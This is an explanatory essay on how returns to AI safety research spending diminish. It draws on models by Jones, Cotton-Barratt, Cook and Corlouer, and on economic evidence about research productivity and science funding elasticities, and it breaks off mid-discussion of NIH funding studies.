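# How returns to AI safety research spending diminish, and what that means for funding

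## What does it mean for research spending to have a returns curve?

AI safety research aims to make advanced AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), control (limiting the damage if it does not) and tests for dangerous abilities. AI companies, governments and charitable foundations pay for it. The research's returns curve shows how the total result changes with their total spending. If the curve is a straight line, twice the money buys twice the result. People usually expect it to flatten, so that later dollars buy less than earlier ones, though very small budgets may buy almost nothing.

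The shape of a returns curve matters more as budgets grow. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, reports commitments of $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding for 2024 and expects more than $1 billion for 2026 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*). Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes how it has tried to divide its money. If the next dollar would do more good in one area than in another, it moves money to the better area until the next dollar would do equal good in both. To apply this rule, the funder needs to know the slope of each area's curve at the current level of spending. The letter also describes a limit of the rule, which is that for many of the funder's best grants, there was nothing to fund until staff had recruited a founder or in effect incubated an organisation.

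Individual donors face the same question. Many Anthropic employees have pledged large gifts, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* recounts a discussion among donors about what a large increase in funding next year would mean for a gift made now. If returns diminish, a dollar given next year will buy less than a dollar given today, but it may buy more if the field is still below some minimum scale.

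Which spending counts as safety research is partly a matter of convention. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, separates capability research, which trains stronger models and tests better methods, from safety research, which makes those models less likely to cause harm. Gan adds that outsiders have trouble telling the two apart and that legitimate safety work can also advance capability. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, count technical knowledge, skilled safety researchers and safe models as research, and put policy work and personal connections with AI developers in a separate category, "influence". A budget that mixes research with influence may well have a different returns curve from a budget for research alone.

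### Total, average and marginal returns

Suppose a fund has spent $100 million on safety research and its results grow with the square root of its spending. Counting money in millions and results in arbitrary units, the total return is √100, or 10 units. The average return is 10 divided by 100, or 0.1 units per million. The marginal return, which is the extra result from a little more money at the current level of spending, is half that. Another million would raise the total to √101, or about 10.05, a gain of about 0.05 units. A donor who judged the next grant by the fund's average return would expect about twice what the grant would deliver.

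Elasticity expresses the same slope in percentages. It is the percentage change in a result when an input changes by one percent. For this fund one percent more money is $1 million, which adds 0.05 to a total of 10, or half a percent, so the elasticity is 0.5. (It always equals the marginal return divided by the average return.)

To interpret an elasticity, one needs to know which result it refers to. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, suggests 0.01 as a plausible lower bound for the elasticity of extinction risk. One percent more spending would then reduce the risk by at least 0.01 percent in relative terms, for example from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. This bound is an economist's rough estimate and isn't based on measurement. It is compatible with an elasticity of 0.5 for research output, since an increase in papers and methods may reduce extinction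 risk by a much smaller percentage.

### The candidate curves

In the table, *x* is total spending and the other letters are constants. The last column gives the marginal return after spending doubles, as a multiple of its value before.

| Curve | Total result at spending *x* | Marginal return when spending doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a·x | unchanged |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 (square root) | a·x^0.5 | × 0.71 |
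| Power law, exponent 0.3 | a·x^0.3 | × 0.62 |
| Logarithmic | a·ln(x/x₀) | × 0.5 |
| Saturating | C·(1 − e^(−kx)) | × e^(−kx): close to 1 early, close to 0 late |
| S-shaped (logistic) | C / (1 + e^(−k(x − m))) | higher if x is below two-thirds of m, lower if above |
| Threshold | 0 below D, V from D onwards | zero on either side of D |

A linear returns curve fits work that repeats one task. The online essay *beware point estimates of problem difficulty* gives cash transfers as an example, because the next one percent of progress is worth about as much as the previous one while very many people remain in extreme poverty.

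Under a power law, output grows as spending raised to a fixed exponent, b, and the elasticity equals b at every level of spending. Doubling the budget multiplies the marginal return by 2^(b − 1), which is where 0.71 and 0.62 come from. As b approaches zero, that multiplier approaches one half, the value for logarithmic returns, which therefore diminish faster than any power law with a positive exponent. Under logarithmic returns, every doubling adds the same amount, so going from $100 million to $200 million achieves as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. The logarithmic formula works only over a middle range, because it gives a negative result below x₀ and grows without limit at high spending, while a probability cannot exceed one.

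Charitable funders often assume the logarithmic curve without saying so. A common way to compare causes is to multiply importance, tractability and neglectedness, where tractability means the share of a problem solved per percentage increase in resources. As *beware point estimates of problem difficulty* explains, holding importance and tractability fixed while the budget grows amounts to assuming logarithmic returns.

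Saturating returns have a ceiling. Jones writes the risk that remains after spending as

(1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·e^(−αNx)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ the removable share of it, α the effectiveness of spending, N the number of people and x what each of them spends. In the baseline δ₀ is 1 percent, half of it is removable, and spending equal to one whole year of GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. One year's GDP then brings the risk down to 0.75 percent, a second year's to 0.625 percent, and no sum can bring it below 0.5 percent. These are assumed values, and Jones tries removable shares anywhere between zero and one. For a fund on a curve like this, the effect of doubling depends on how far along it is. If its spending has removed a tenth of the removable risk, doubling leaves the marginal return at 90 percent of its old value. If it has removed four-fifths, doubling leaves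 only 20 percent.

Marginal returns can start low on the S-shaped and threshold curves. A mathematical proof is the extreme case, since 99 of the 100 necessary steps are worth far less than all 100. Each extra dollar produces no visible result until spending reaches the threshold D, and the dollar that reaches D yields the entire value V. The logistic curve in the table is a smoothed version, with marginal returns that rise until spending reaches the midpoint m and then fall.

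### From money to knowledge, and from knowledge to lower risk

Spending on safety research lowers risk in two stages. The money pays for safety knowledge, the accumulated results that make AI systems less dangerous, and developers who use this knowledge face a lower risk. Each stage has its own returns curve, and the overall curve from spending to risk reduction need not resemble either.

Suppose each doubling of spending adds half a unit of knowledge, and each unit of knowledge halves the remaining risk. Knowledge then grows logarithmically with spending, and risk falls exponentially with knowledge. If the risk is 10 percent after $100 million, it is 7.1 percent after $200 million, 5 percent after $400 million and 2.5 percent after $1.6 billion. Risk is inversely proportional to the square root of spending, which is a power law. With each doubling, the amount of risk that the next dollar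 removes falls to 0.35 times what it was. If risk reduction were logarithmic in spending, that amount would only halve, so a funder who assumed this would overestimate the value of later spending.

Gan uses an exponential link of this kind. In that model, safety knowledge scales down the hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe arrives given that none has happened yet. The model starts with 5 percent of a company's computing power in safety research. At that point, half of the learning would happen without any dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling the share to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. But if that faster pace continues throughout the model's 18-month scenario, the hazard at the end is about 27 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Gan fitted the speed of learning to another group's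 judgment about risk, so the figure illustrates the mechanism and does not estimate what safety research achieves.

A chain can also have rising returns even if one of its links has steadily diminishing returns. For the fund with square-root returns, for example, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe could be an S-shaped function of knowledge with its midpoint at 15 units.

| Total spending | Knowledge (units) | Chance of success | Gain per extra $1 million since the row above |
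|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 5 | 0.7% | |
| $100 million | 10 | 7.6% | 0.09 points |
| $225 million | 15 | 50% | 0.34 points |
| $400 million | 20 | 92.4% | 0.24 points |
| $625 million | 25 | 99.3% | 0.03 points |

The steepness of the S-curve, 0.5 per unit, is invented for this example. Each million buys less knowledge than the one before, so someone who measured only research output would see diminishing returns throughout. But the millions between $100 million and $225 million do nearly four times as much for safety as those just before them.

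Cook and Corlouer built a model in which research grows with yearly spending to the power 0.3, so doubling a year's spending yields 1.23 times as much research. Success is an S-shaped function of how prepared the funders are when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. The model's score, roughly the chance that AGI goes well, was 0.09 when funders started with a tenth of the assumed $4 billion, 0.32 with all of it and 0.67 with ten times as much. Across this range, each extra dollar adds less than the one before, so the curve of score against starting money is not S-shaped. One likely reason is that the model averages over many possible arrival dates, which smooths the steep part of the S. Returns still diminish more slowly than they would on a logarithmic curve, because the second tenfold increase adds more than the first. The exponent of 0.3 is Cook's own guess, with a 90 percent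 range of 0.1 to 0.6, and Cook describes having "spent at least five minutes thinking about each" of the model's inputs, "sometimes no more".

### Returns expected in advance and returns seen afterwards

A threshold looks quite different before and after anyone has found it. Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers a problem that yields completely once total spending reaches its difficulty D and not at all before. Afterwards the curve is a step. Beforehand nobody knows D, and the uncertainty turns the step into a smooth slope. If D is equally likely to fall within any doubling between a lower bound x and an upper bound y, the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is

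ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

and an extra unit of spending at z adds 1/(z·w) to that chance, where w is ln(y/x), the width of the uncertainty.

Let the bounds be $10 million and $10 billion. After $100 million the fund has covered one of three tenfold steps, so its chance of having solved the problem is one in three. The next $100 million adds 10 percentage points, and so does any other doubling within the range. These are logarithmic returns in expectation, from a problem whose actual returns are all-or-nothing. (In a companion essay Cotton-Barratt argues that a field containing many such problems can show roughly logarithmic returns afterwards as well.)

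A project that has spent $100 million without a result may have been a good investment, and may still be one. Its failure so far rules out the possibility that the problem was easy enough to solve for less, so if the fund has learned nothing else, the chance that the next $100 million solves it rises from 10 percent to 15 percent. A funder who assumed that the problem would take exactly $150 million to solve would credit the second $100 million with the entire value of the solution, ten times what the wide range supports. *beware point estimates of problem difficulty* makes this objection to the argument that one determined push will make the difference in AI alignment. That argument gets stronger as the uncertainty narrows. With bounds of $50 million and $500 million, the second $100 million would add 30 percentage points to the chance of success.

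### A year's budget and a running total

"Doubling the spending" can mean doubling this year's budget or doubling everything ever spent. In the formulas of Jones and Cotton-Barratt, only total spending matters, regardless of how fast the money is spent. In the model of Cook and Corlouer, returns diminish within each year, and the yearly results are added together. In its simplest version, where old research keeps its value, $100 million a year for ten years produces five times as much research as $1 billion in a single year. Doubling the yearly budget multiplies the research by 1.23, while doubling the number of years doubles it.

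Some penalty for spending quickly is plausible. Coefficient Giving notes that organisations need time to hire, expand and make plans, so money today is worth more to them than the same money in two years. The size of the penalty would be hard to estimate from the history of a growing field. When a budget grows by a steady percentage each year, annual and cumulative spending grow at the same rate, so we cannot tell from a record of spending and results which of the two the results depend on.

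## Are ideas getting harder to find?

AI safety research is too young to have a long record of spending and results. Economists have such records for computer chips, crops, medicines and the US economy as a whole, and have used them to study whether each researcher achieves less than in the past. The best-known answer is that each achieves much less. That answer depends on how economists measure progress, and even where it holds, a funder can't use it to work out what a larger budget would achieve this year.

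### The idea production function

Growth economists describe research with an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from research effort and the existing stock of ideas. A common form is

dA/dt = θ · S^λ · A^(1 − β)

A is the stock of ideas, which economists usually infer from the level of a technology, and dA/dt is how much research adds to that stock per year. S is research effort, for example the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the scale.

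The exponent λ is the elasticity of new ideas with respect to research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas in a year. If it is below 1, they find less than twice as many, for instance because some duplicate each other's work. If it is 0, adding researchers doesn't change the number of ideas found.

The exponent 1 − β describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Existing ideas can help, since researchers build on them, or hinder, since the easy discoveries have already been made. The table shows what happens if research effort stays constant.

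| β | Effect of existing ideas on the search | Progress with constant effort |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | They help more than proportionally | Percentage growth keeps rising |
| 0 | They help proportionally | Constant percentage growth |
| Between 0 and 1 | They help less than proportionally | Larger steps each year, but falling percentage growth |
| 1 | None | Equal steps each year |
| Above 1 | They hinder | Smaller steps each year |

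Paul Romer's 1990 model of economic growth has λ = 1 and β = 0, so a permanent increase in the number of researchers raises the growth rate for good. According to the online essay *Draft for comment*, Romer chose this form partly because it was "convenient analytically". He left it to later evidence whether research opportunities were running out. In 1995 Charles Jones, who later modelled spending on extinction risk, pointed out that the number of US scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly 1 million in 1987, but economic growth had not sped up to match. Jones therefore let β take values above zero.

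The main point of *Draft for comment* is that technology doesn't have to stagnate when ideas get harder to find. With a positive β, it can still grow at a constant percentage rate if research effort keeps growing too. Technology then grows λ/β times as fast as effort. If λ is 1 and β is 2, for example, effort has to grow by 4 percent a year to sustain 2 percent growth in technology.

The equation also implies a returns curve. When λ is 1, every researcher-year adds the same amount to A^β, regardless of when it happens. In the long run, technology is therefore roughly proportional to total research effort raised to the power 1/β. A β of 2 gives the square-root curve, and a β of 1 gives a straight line. With a β of 0.5, doubling total effort quadruples technology.

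### The evidence for a decline

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested Romer's assumption on individual technologies, firms and the whole US economy. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers. If β is zero, this ratio should stay constant. They found it falling nearly everywhere they looked.

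The effective number of researchers is R&D spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers. In an example from Clancy's OECD review, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, an industry that spends $20 million when scientists earn $20,000 has 1,000 effective researchers, as does one that spends $80 million when they earn $80,000. The actual headcount may be lower, because some of the money pays for equipment. Without this adjustment, the test would be biased against Romer's model, in which wages rise along with technology. The same number of researchers would cost more each year, so growth per dollar would fall even if ideas were no harder to find.

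The clearest case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The 2017 working-paper version of "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom, Jones and colleagues) adds up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. Effective research rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the growth rate of transistor counts stayed at about 35 percent a year. Each doubling therefore took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. That factor ranges from 8 to 26 depending on which parts of the firms' spending are included. Counting only Intel gives a factor of 347, but Intel did just 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971.

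| Case | Rise in research effort | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | × 18 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| US economy, 1930s to 2000s | × 23 | −5.1% | 2.5 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | × 23 | −9.9% | 6.4 |
| Soybean yields, 1969–2009 | × 23 | −7.3% | 5.5 |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 | × 11 | −3.4% | 1.8 |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | × 6 | −6.1% | 5.7 |
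| New drugs approved, from 1970 | × 9 | −3.5% | |
| Cancer, 1975–2006 | × 14 | −5.1% | |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | × 16 | −10.1% | |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | × 24 | −7.2% | |

The values of β come from the *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019). There they assumed that wages grew one percentage point a year faster than in their main results, which makes the declines somewhat smaller. They also assumed that λ is 1.

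The crop rows count only research on seeds. When Bloom and colleagues added research on crop protection, such as pesticides, the decline in research productivity for corn shrank to 6.2 percent a year, and research productivity for cotton rose by 1.3 percent a year. The disease rows, which measure effort by the number of published clinical trials, are just as sensitive to the choice of input. If effort is measured by all medical publications instead, the decline for cancer as a whole is only 0.6 percent a year.

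"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures results in medicine by the number of drugs approved or the years of life saved, without converting them into percentage growth. The years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial fell from more than 8 in 1985 to just over one in 2006. Research productivity for cancer had risen until the mid-1980s. For new drugs, it had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007 but then partly recovered, and by 2014 it was down by a factor of 5 overall.

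The firm data are weaker, as Bloom and colleagues acknowledge, but they cover more of the economy. Research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of the listed US firms in the sample, by about 10 percent a year on average. In the 2019 appendix, the yearly decline is 13.5 percent when success is measured by employment growth and 3.4 percent when it is measured by growth in sales per worker.

For the economy as a whole, technology is measured by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Research productivity, meaning the growth of total factor productivity per effective researcher, fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s. At that rate it halves about every 14 years, so research effort must double in the same time to keep growth constant. Research effort rose by a factor of 23 over the period, while growth slowed by less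 than a factor of 2. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the fact that growth didn't speed up as research expanded. If something unrelated to research held growth back during those decades, its effect would be included in the measured fall in research productivity.

### Percentage growth or equal steps

When the working paper came out, the economist Brad DeLong accepted that constant exponential growth had become harder to achieve but asked "why should that be the benchmark?", adding that he needed to think about it more (DeLong 2017, *Should-Read*). Bloom and colleagues chose that benchmark because, in growth models, constant percentage growth in incomes requires constant percentage improvements in technology. They concede that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

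Clancy illustrates the disagreement with corn. Between 1980 and 2008, total US agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. Since yields went from about 100 bushels per acre to 150, the growth rate fell from 1.5 percent to 1 percent. Whether ideas became harder to find therefore depends on whether progress is measured by the growth rate, which fell, or by the bushels added each year, which stayed the same.

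The values of β show which of the declines depend on this choice. A β between 0 and 1 means that percentage growth per researcher falls while absolute progress per researcher rises. Moore's law, the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, is an extreme case, with a β of 0.2. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors per chip by about 3 million, and the number added each year rises by the same factor. Research effort rose only 18-fold, so each effective researcher added more than 150,000 times as many transistors per chip in 2014 as in 1971.

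The US economy and the four crops all have a β above 1, so their declines remain when growth is measured in absolute units. Corn yields have roughly doubled, so the 52-fold fall in percentage growth per researcher is still about a 26-fold fall in bushels gained per researcher. This only appears to contradict Clancy's example, because Clancy counts all agricultural research and Bloom and colleagues count research on corn seed. The medical declines also remain, because they were already in absolute units.

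The right benchmark for safety research depends on how knowledge lowers risk. If risk falls exponentially with knowledge, as in the earlier example, each equal step in knowledge cuts risk by the same percentage. Evidence that exponential growth in knowledge had become harder would then be a poor guide to the value of further research.

### New technologies and imperfect statistics

Guzey and Rischel made a different objection in 2021. As Clancy describes it, they argued that most technological progress comes from entirely new kinds of technology, which can more than make up for diminishing returns within each existing kind. For example, people invented cars instead of just breeding faster horses. Guzey and Rischel also objected to ever using total factor productivity to measure innovation.

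Two findings count against the first point. Medical research moved through antibiotics, chemotherapy and gene therapy, and Bloom and colleagues still found fewer years of life saved per trial. Firms can switch to new technologies whenever those are more profitable, yet the firm results also show a decline. A narrow measure can still miss a change in the direction of research. Clancy cites Kressel, who points out that chip makers have put much of their research into energy efficiency, which a count of transistors leaves out.

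Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues found a similar pattern in economics in *The Life Cycle of Ideas* (2026). They sorted 300,000 articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics. A topic's share of publications usually rises, peaks and then declines, while the field's total output keeps growing. This is consistent with researchers moving on when a topic is exhausted, but publication shares do not measure how much each topic yielded per researcher.

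The objection to total factor productivity is harder to answer. Total factor productivity is the part of output that labour and capital don't account for, so it changes for many reasons besides new ideas. Clancy cites an analysis by Vollrath that attributes part of the US slowdown since 2000 to higher spending on services and to workers moving between regions less often. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) adds that estimates depend on how one measures education, the shares of income going to labour and capital, and even GDP in countries such as China. These problems weaken the result for the US economy, but not the results for crops, drugs or diseases, which do not use total factor productivity.

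### More researchers, but less able ones

Research productivity could also fall without ideas getting harder to find. If the most able people become researchers first, average ability falls as the profession expands, and each researcher finds fewer ideas. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimated this effect from data on earnings in different sectors, using a growth model in which workers choose whether to enter research. They concluded that average ability has fallen substantially and that this explains a substantial part of the decline in research productivity.

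On their account, this part of the decline is temporary and ends when the share of the workforce doing research stops growing. A forecaster who attributes the whole decline to β would therefore be too pessimistic.

Bloom and colleagues tried to deal with this problem by dividing total research spending by average wages. Less able researchers earn less, so they add less to spending and count as less than one effective researcher. But this only works if pay closely reflects ability, and Erdil and colleagues caution that it may not capture the difference between the average researcher and the next one hired. A safety field that grows several-fold in a few years could have the same problem, which could not be detected from its budget alone.

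### Fewer ideas, or less growth from each idea?

Bloom and colleagues compare research effort directly with growth. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) split this comparison into two steps, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth. They measured ideas by patents, which they linked to Census records of US firms from 1977 to 2021. They found the same overall pattern as Bloom and colleagues, with R&D tripling while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat.

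The first step has not deteriorated, according to their results. Patents per inflation-adjusted R&D dollar rose between 1977 and 2017, as did breakthrough patents (those that differ in wording from earlier patents but resemble later ones) and citations by other firms. Among publicly listed companies, the simple count of patents per dollar did fall, which may explain why earlier studies found a decline. These companies' share of US patents fell from 63 percent at the start of the period to 55 percent at the end.

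Fort and colleagues also estimated how a firm's patents change when it changes its R&D spending. The elasticity rose from 0.26 to 0.48. They warn against reading this as cause and effect, but if it were, doubling a firm's R&D would have given it 20 percent more patents in the late 1970s and 39 percent more in the 2010s. Although patents per dollar rose over the decades, a firm that doubled its spending at any given time could expect much less than twice as many patents.

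The second step has also held up. A firm whose stock of patents grows faster tends to have faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship has not weakened. But the growth that remains after accounting for patents has declined, especially since 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from each other's ideas.

*The Rising Returns to R&D*, a 2025 working paper from the US Census Bureau, reaches a compatible result without relying on patents. It finds that in US manufacturing between 1976 and 2018, both the elasticity of productivity with respect to R&D and the marginal return to R&D rose sharply. It also finds that the results of R&D became obsolete faster and that technological rivalry between firms increased. This could explain how returns rose for individual firms while overall growth stayed flat, because some of one firm's gains from research may be its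 competitors' losses.

These studies weaken the claim that ideas themselves are getting harder to find, but patents are an imperfect count of ideas. Firms keep some inventions secret, and changes in patent law can alter the number of patents without any change in research. Fort and colleagues accept that unpatented ideas might matter more for growth and might have become harder to find. The stable link between patents and growth is some evidence against this, but it concerns each firm's own sales, so it cannot rule out a decline in the benefit to everyone else.

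Measures of scientific research show a similar gap between quantity and importance. Clancy reports that the number of papers per author was stable for most of the twentieth century and has risen slightly since. But the share of Nobel prizes for discoveries published in the preceding 20 years has fallen from nearly 90 percent before the 1970s to about 50 percent. In samples of equal size, the number of distinct phrases in paper titles grew for most of the period after 1900 and has declined since 2005. Safety research produces papers and methods, so these measures are closer to its output than crop yields are. The number of safety papers per dollar could rise for years while their contribution to lowering risk fell.

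### What the records can reveal about λ and β

Even with perfect data, it would be difficult to estimate the two exponents separately. Erdil and colleagues compare several estimation methods. The simplest, which Bloom and colleagues use, divides the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of research effort. When both grow steadily, this gives the ratio λ/β, but many pairs of λ and β have the same ratio. Separating them requires periods in which research effort changed abruptly, or outside information about one of the exponents.

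A regression uses more of the year-to-year variation but needs a lot of data. Erdil and colleagues propose two further methods that treat progress as partly random. One finds the values that make the observed record most likely, and the other combines the record with prior beliefs, which helps when data are scarce. Randomness can matter a lot in a short record. For example, the chess program Stockfish improved gradually for years, then jumped in 2020 when its developers added neural networks. Someone who fitted a smooth curve through that jump could easily attribute the extra progress to that year's effort.

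The measure of effort is often the weakest part of an estimate of research productivity. A researcher who studies chess programs could count only the people who work on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count grows much faster because it starts near zero, so research productivity appears to fall more. Measuring effort by spending adds another problem, because a sudden increase can raise salaries and other prices without buying proportionally more research.

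Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of effort fits the data significantly better than the assumption that λ is zero, meaning that effort has no effect. Hardly anyone believes that assumption, but the data often cannot rule it out, which shows how much published estimates depend on their authors' assumptions. Pooling many studies helps somewhat. Erdil and colleagues cite one meta-analysis that found weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas, and another that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort at a given time. The second result conflicts with the λ of 1 that Bloom and colleagues use.

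### A long decline and a larger budget this year

Repeating Bloom and colleagues' calculation for AI safety would require a measure of safety knowledge, and there is no accepted one. Even with such a measure, the field's growth would make the result hard to interpret. Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for 2026 are about six times those for 2024. If safety knowledge grew at the same rate in both years, the calculation would show a nearly sixfold fall in research productivity, before adjusting for wages. This might be only because the new teams had not finished anything yet.

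Even if research productivity reliably declines over the long run, the value of a larger budget remains uncertain. The table below shows two imaginary fields in which research effort grows by 4 percent a year. Funders then double the effort in each field, and it keeps growing at 4 percent a year from the higher level.

| | Field with λ = 1, β = 2 | Field with λ = 0.25, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of technology before the doubling | 2% a year | 2% a year |
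| Fall in research productivity before the doubling | about 4% a year | about 4% a year |
| Extra ideas just after the doubling | 100% | 19% |
| Lead over the old path after ten years | 15% | 4% |
| Lead over the old path in the very long run | 41% | 41% |

Before the doubling, the two fields have identical records. The long-run gain from the extra money is also the same in both, because it depends only on λ/β. But after ten years, the first field has gained about four times as much as the second. For a funder who expects the most dangerous AI systems to arrive within a decade, this difference matters far more than the long-run result, and it can't be inferred from the historical decline.

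Bloom and colleagues knew of this limitation, but they set λ to 1 in their main results because there was no consensus on its value and a lower value would change the size of the declines, not their direction. They also expected λ to differ between the short and the long run. If research doubled within a single year, duplication and a shortage of talent could well reduce what the extra money achieved. Gradual growth would leave more time to train people and find separate problems for them.

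## How much more research does a doubled budget buy?

If a field doubles its budget within a year, it usually gets less than twice as much research. Some of the money raises the pay of people already in the field, and some pays for work that overlaps with other work or has to wait for earlier results. The elasticity of research output with respect to money measures the combined loss. Studies of science funding, none of which covers AI safety, give values from about 0.2 to slightly above 1, many of them below 0.6. At 0.2 a doubled budget buys 15 percent more output, and at 0.6 it buys 52 percent more.

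### Where the extra money goes

Salaries make up most research spending, and the number of scientists responds little to pay, so some of any funding increase goes to higher wages. Using US survey data on earnings, Goolsbee (1998) found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that government R&D spending raised scientists' wages significantly, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Estimates that ignore this may overstate the effect of R&D policy by 30 to 50 percent. If so, about a quarter to a third of the extra money buys no additional research.

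This loss depends on the supply elasticity of researchers, ε, which is the percentage change in their number when pay rises by one percent. If the whole budget goes to salaries, doubling it multiplies the number of researchers by 2^(ε/(1 + ε)).

| Supply elasticity ε | Researchers after the budget doubles | Pay after the budget doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +26% | +59% |
| 1 | +41% | +41% |
| 4 | +74% | +15% |

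Safety research also needs computing power, and a small field can buy more of it without raising its price, so the loss on that spending should be somewhat smaller.

The supply of researchers responds more when people have time to train. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists?*, Romer (2001) criticised US policy for subsidising the demand for scientists without asking whether universities would train more of them. Even if they do, funding may stop rising by the time the new scientists are ready. The US government doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), its medical research agency, in the five years to 2003, then kept it roughly flat before inflation. Students who began a doctorate when the budget started to rise would have finished at about the time it stopped rising.

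Recruiting established scientists from other topics is faster, but it is expensive. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examines which scientists responded when the NIH invited applications on topics it had chosen. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the topic's similarity to a scientist's earlier work mattered much more than the money on offer. The abstract of an earlier draft, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), reports that the NIH had to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to shift a scientist's direction by one standard deviation. The draft describes a shift of that size as a small difference in substance. The cost may still be worth paying, because the scientists who pursued these grants appear to have been more productive. For a safety funder, the cheapest recruits are probably machine-learning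 researchers whose work already overlaps with safety.

Researchers also duplicate more of each other's work as a field gets more crowded. Suppose a field has 100 equally promising approaches and each researcher picks one without knowing what the others have picked. Ten researchers will cover 9.6 approaches on average and 20 will cover 18.2, so doubling the field nearly doubles its coverage. But 100 researchers will cover 63 and 200 will cover 87, an increase of only 37 percent. Researchers can reduce duplication by telling each other what they are working on, though some duplication is useful because a second team can catch the first team's mistakes.

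In the idea production function, the duplication effect lowers λ, the elasticity of new ideas with respect to research effort. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found an average elasticity of only about 0.2, with some signs of publication bias. Duplication is probably not the only reason this figure is low. Estimates were higher when studies measured effort by the number of research workers, as one would expect if spending figures also reflect rising pay. They were also higher when studies used statistical methods designed to separate cause from correlation.

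A larger budget also lets a funder support projects it ranked lower. How much this lowers returns depends on how well the funder can rank them. If the rankings were no better than chance, the next project would be as good, on average, as those ranked above it. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, mention Berg's finding that reviewers' scores for NIH applications did not correlate strongly with the applicants' later productivity. But in their own Canadian data, a researcher's output in one four-year period was the best predictor of output in the next. A funder who selects people by past output should therefore expect the researchers it adds to be less productive as its budget grows, while one who relies on reviewers' opinions of proposals might see little decline.

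### Steps that must follow one another

Some work cannot start until other work has finished. If a research programme would take one team ten years, and four of those years are steps that must be done in order, teams can divide only the other six between them. Two teams would finish in seven years and four teams in five and a half, but no number of teams could finish in less than four.

A funder with many unrelated questions can avoid much of this loss by starting twice as many programmes at once. After a delay, the field produces results at twice the rate. Sequential steps limit how soon a particular result can arrive more than they limit the number of results. This matters for safety research that must be finished before a certain kind of AI system exists. If a programme includes eight years of sequential steps and the system arrives in five, the programme will finish too late whatever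 its budget.

A funder can speed up research somewhat by paying teams to begin the second step before they know the result of the first. If the first step has three possible outcomes that each require a different follow-up, the funder can start all three follow-ups immediately and expect to discard two. Preparing for two uncertain steps in this way takes nine projects, so saving time gets more expensive with each further step.

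These losses multiply. Suppose the elasticity of researcher supply is 1 in the first year, and λ is 0.75 because of duplication and sequential work. A doubled budget then buys 41 percent more researchers, who produce 30 percent more ideas. If training and recruitment later raise the supply elasticity to 4, the same budget buys 74 percent more researchers and 52 percent more ideas. These values are invented, but they illustrate why a funder who judged a large increase after one year could seriously underestimate its eventual effect.

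### Comparing scientists and fields that got different amounts

Funders tend to give more money to promising people and topics, which would do better anyway. To measure the effect of the money itself, economists look for cases where luck partly determined who got it.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, found such cases in the NIH's funding rules. Committees organised by scientific topic score and rank the applications. Each institute, which usually covers a group of diseases, then funds the applications assigned to it in order of their rank within their own committee, until its budget runs out. An application's chances therefore depend partly on which other applications its committee happened to review. In one illustration, two areas of cancer research, cell signalling and tumour physiology, each have five applications close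 to the cut-off, with the same average scores and ranks, but one area gets $6 million for these applications and the other gets $4 million.

Azoulay and colleagues linked 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005 to later patents by companies. They found that an extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.3 more patents. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from almost zero to 4.6. The average area received $41 million a year and had about 25 related patents, so 1 percent more money led to roughly 0.38 percent more patents. When they used all differences in funding instead of only those due to luck, the increase was 0.59 percent.

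The elasticity of 0.38 comes from fitting a straight line, on which every $10 million has the same effect, so it isn't evidence of strongly diminishing returns. It is below one because companies would have obtained many of the patents without NIH money in that area. On this line, an average area with no NIH funding would still have about 15 related patents.

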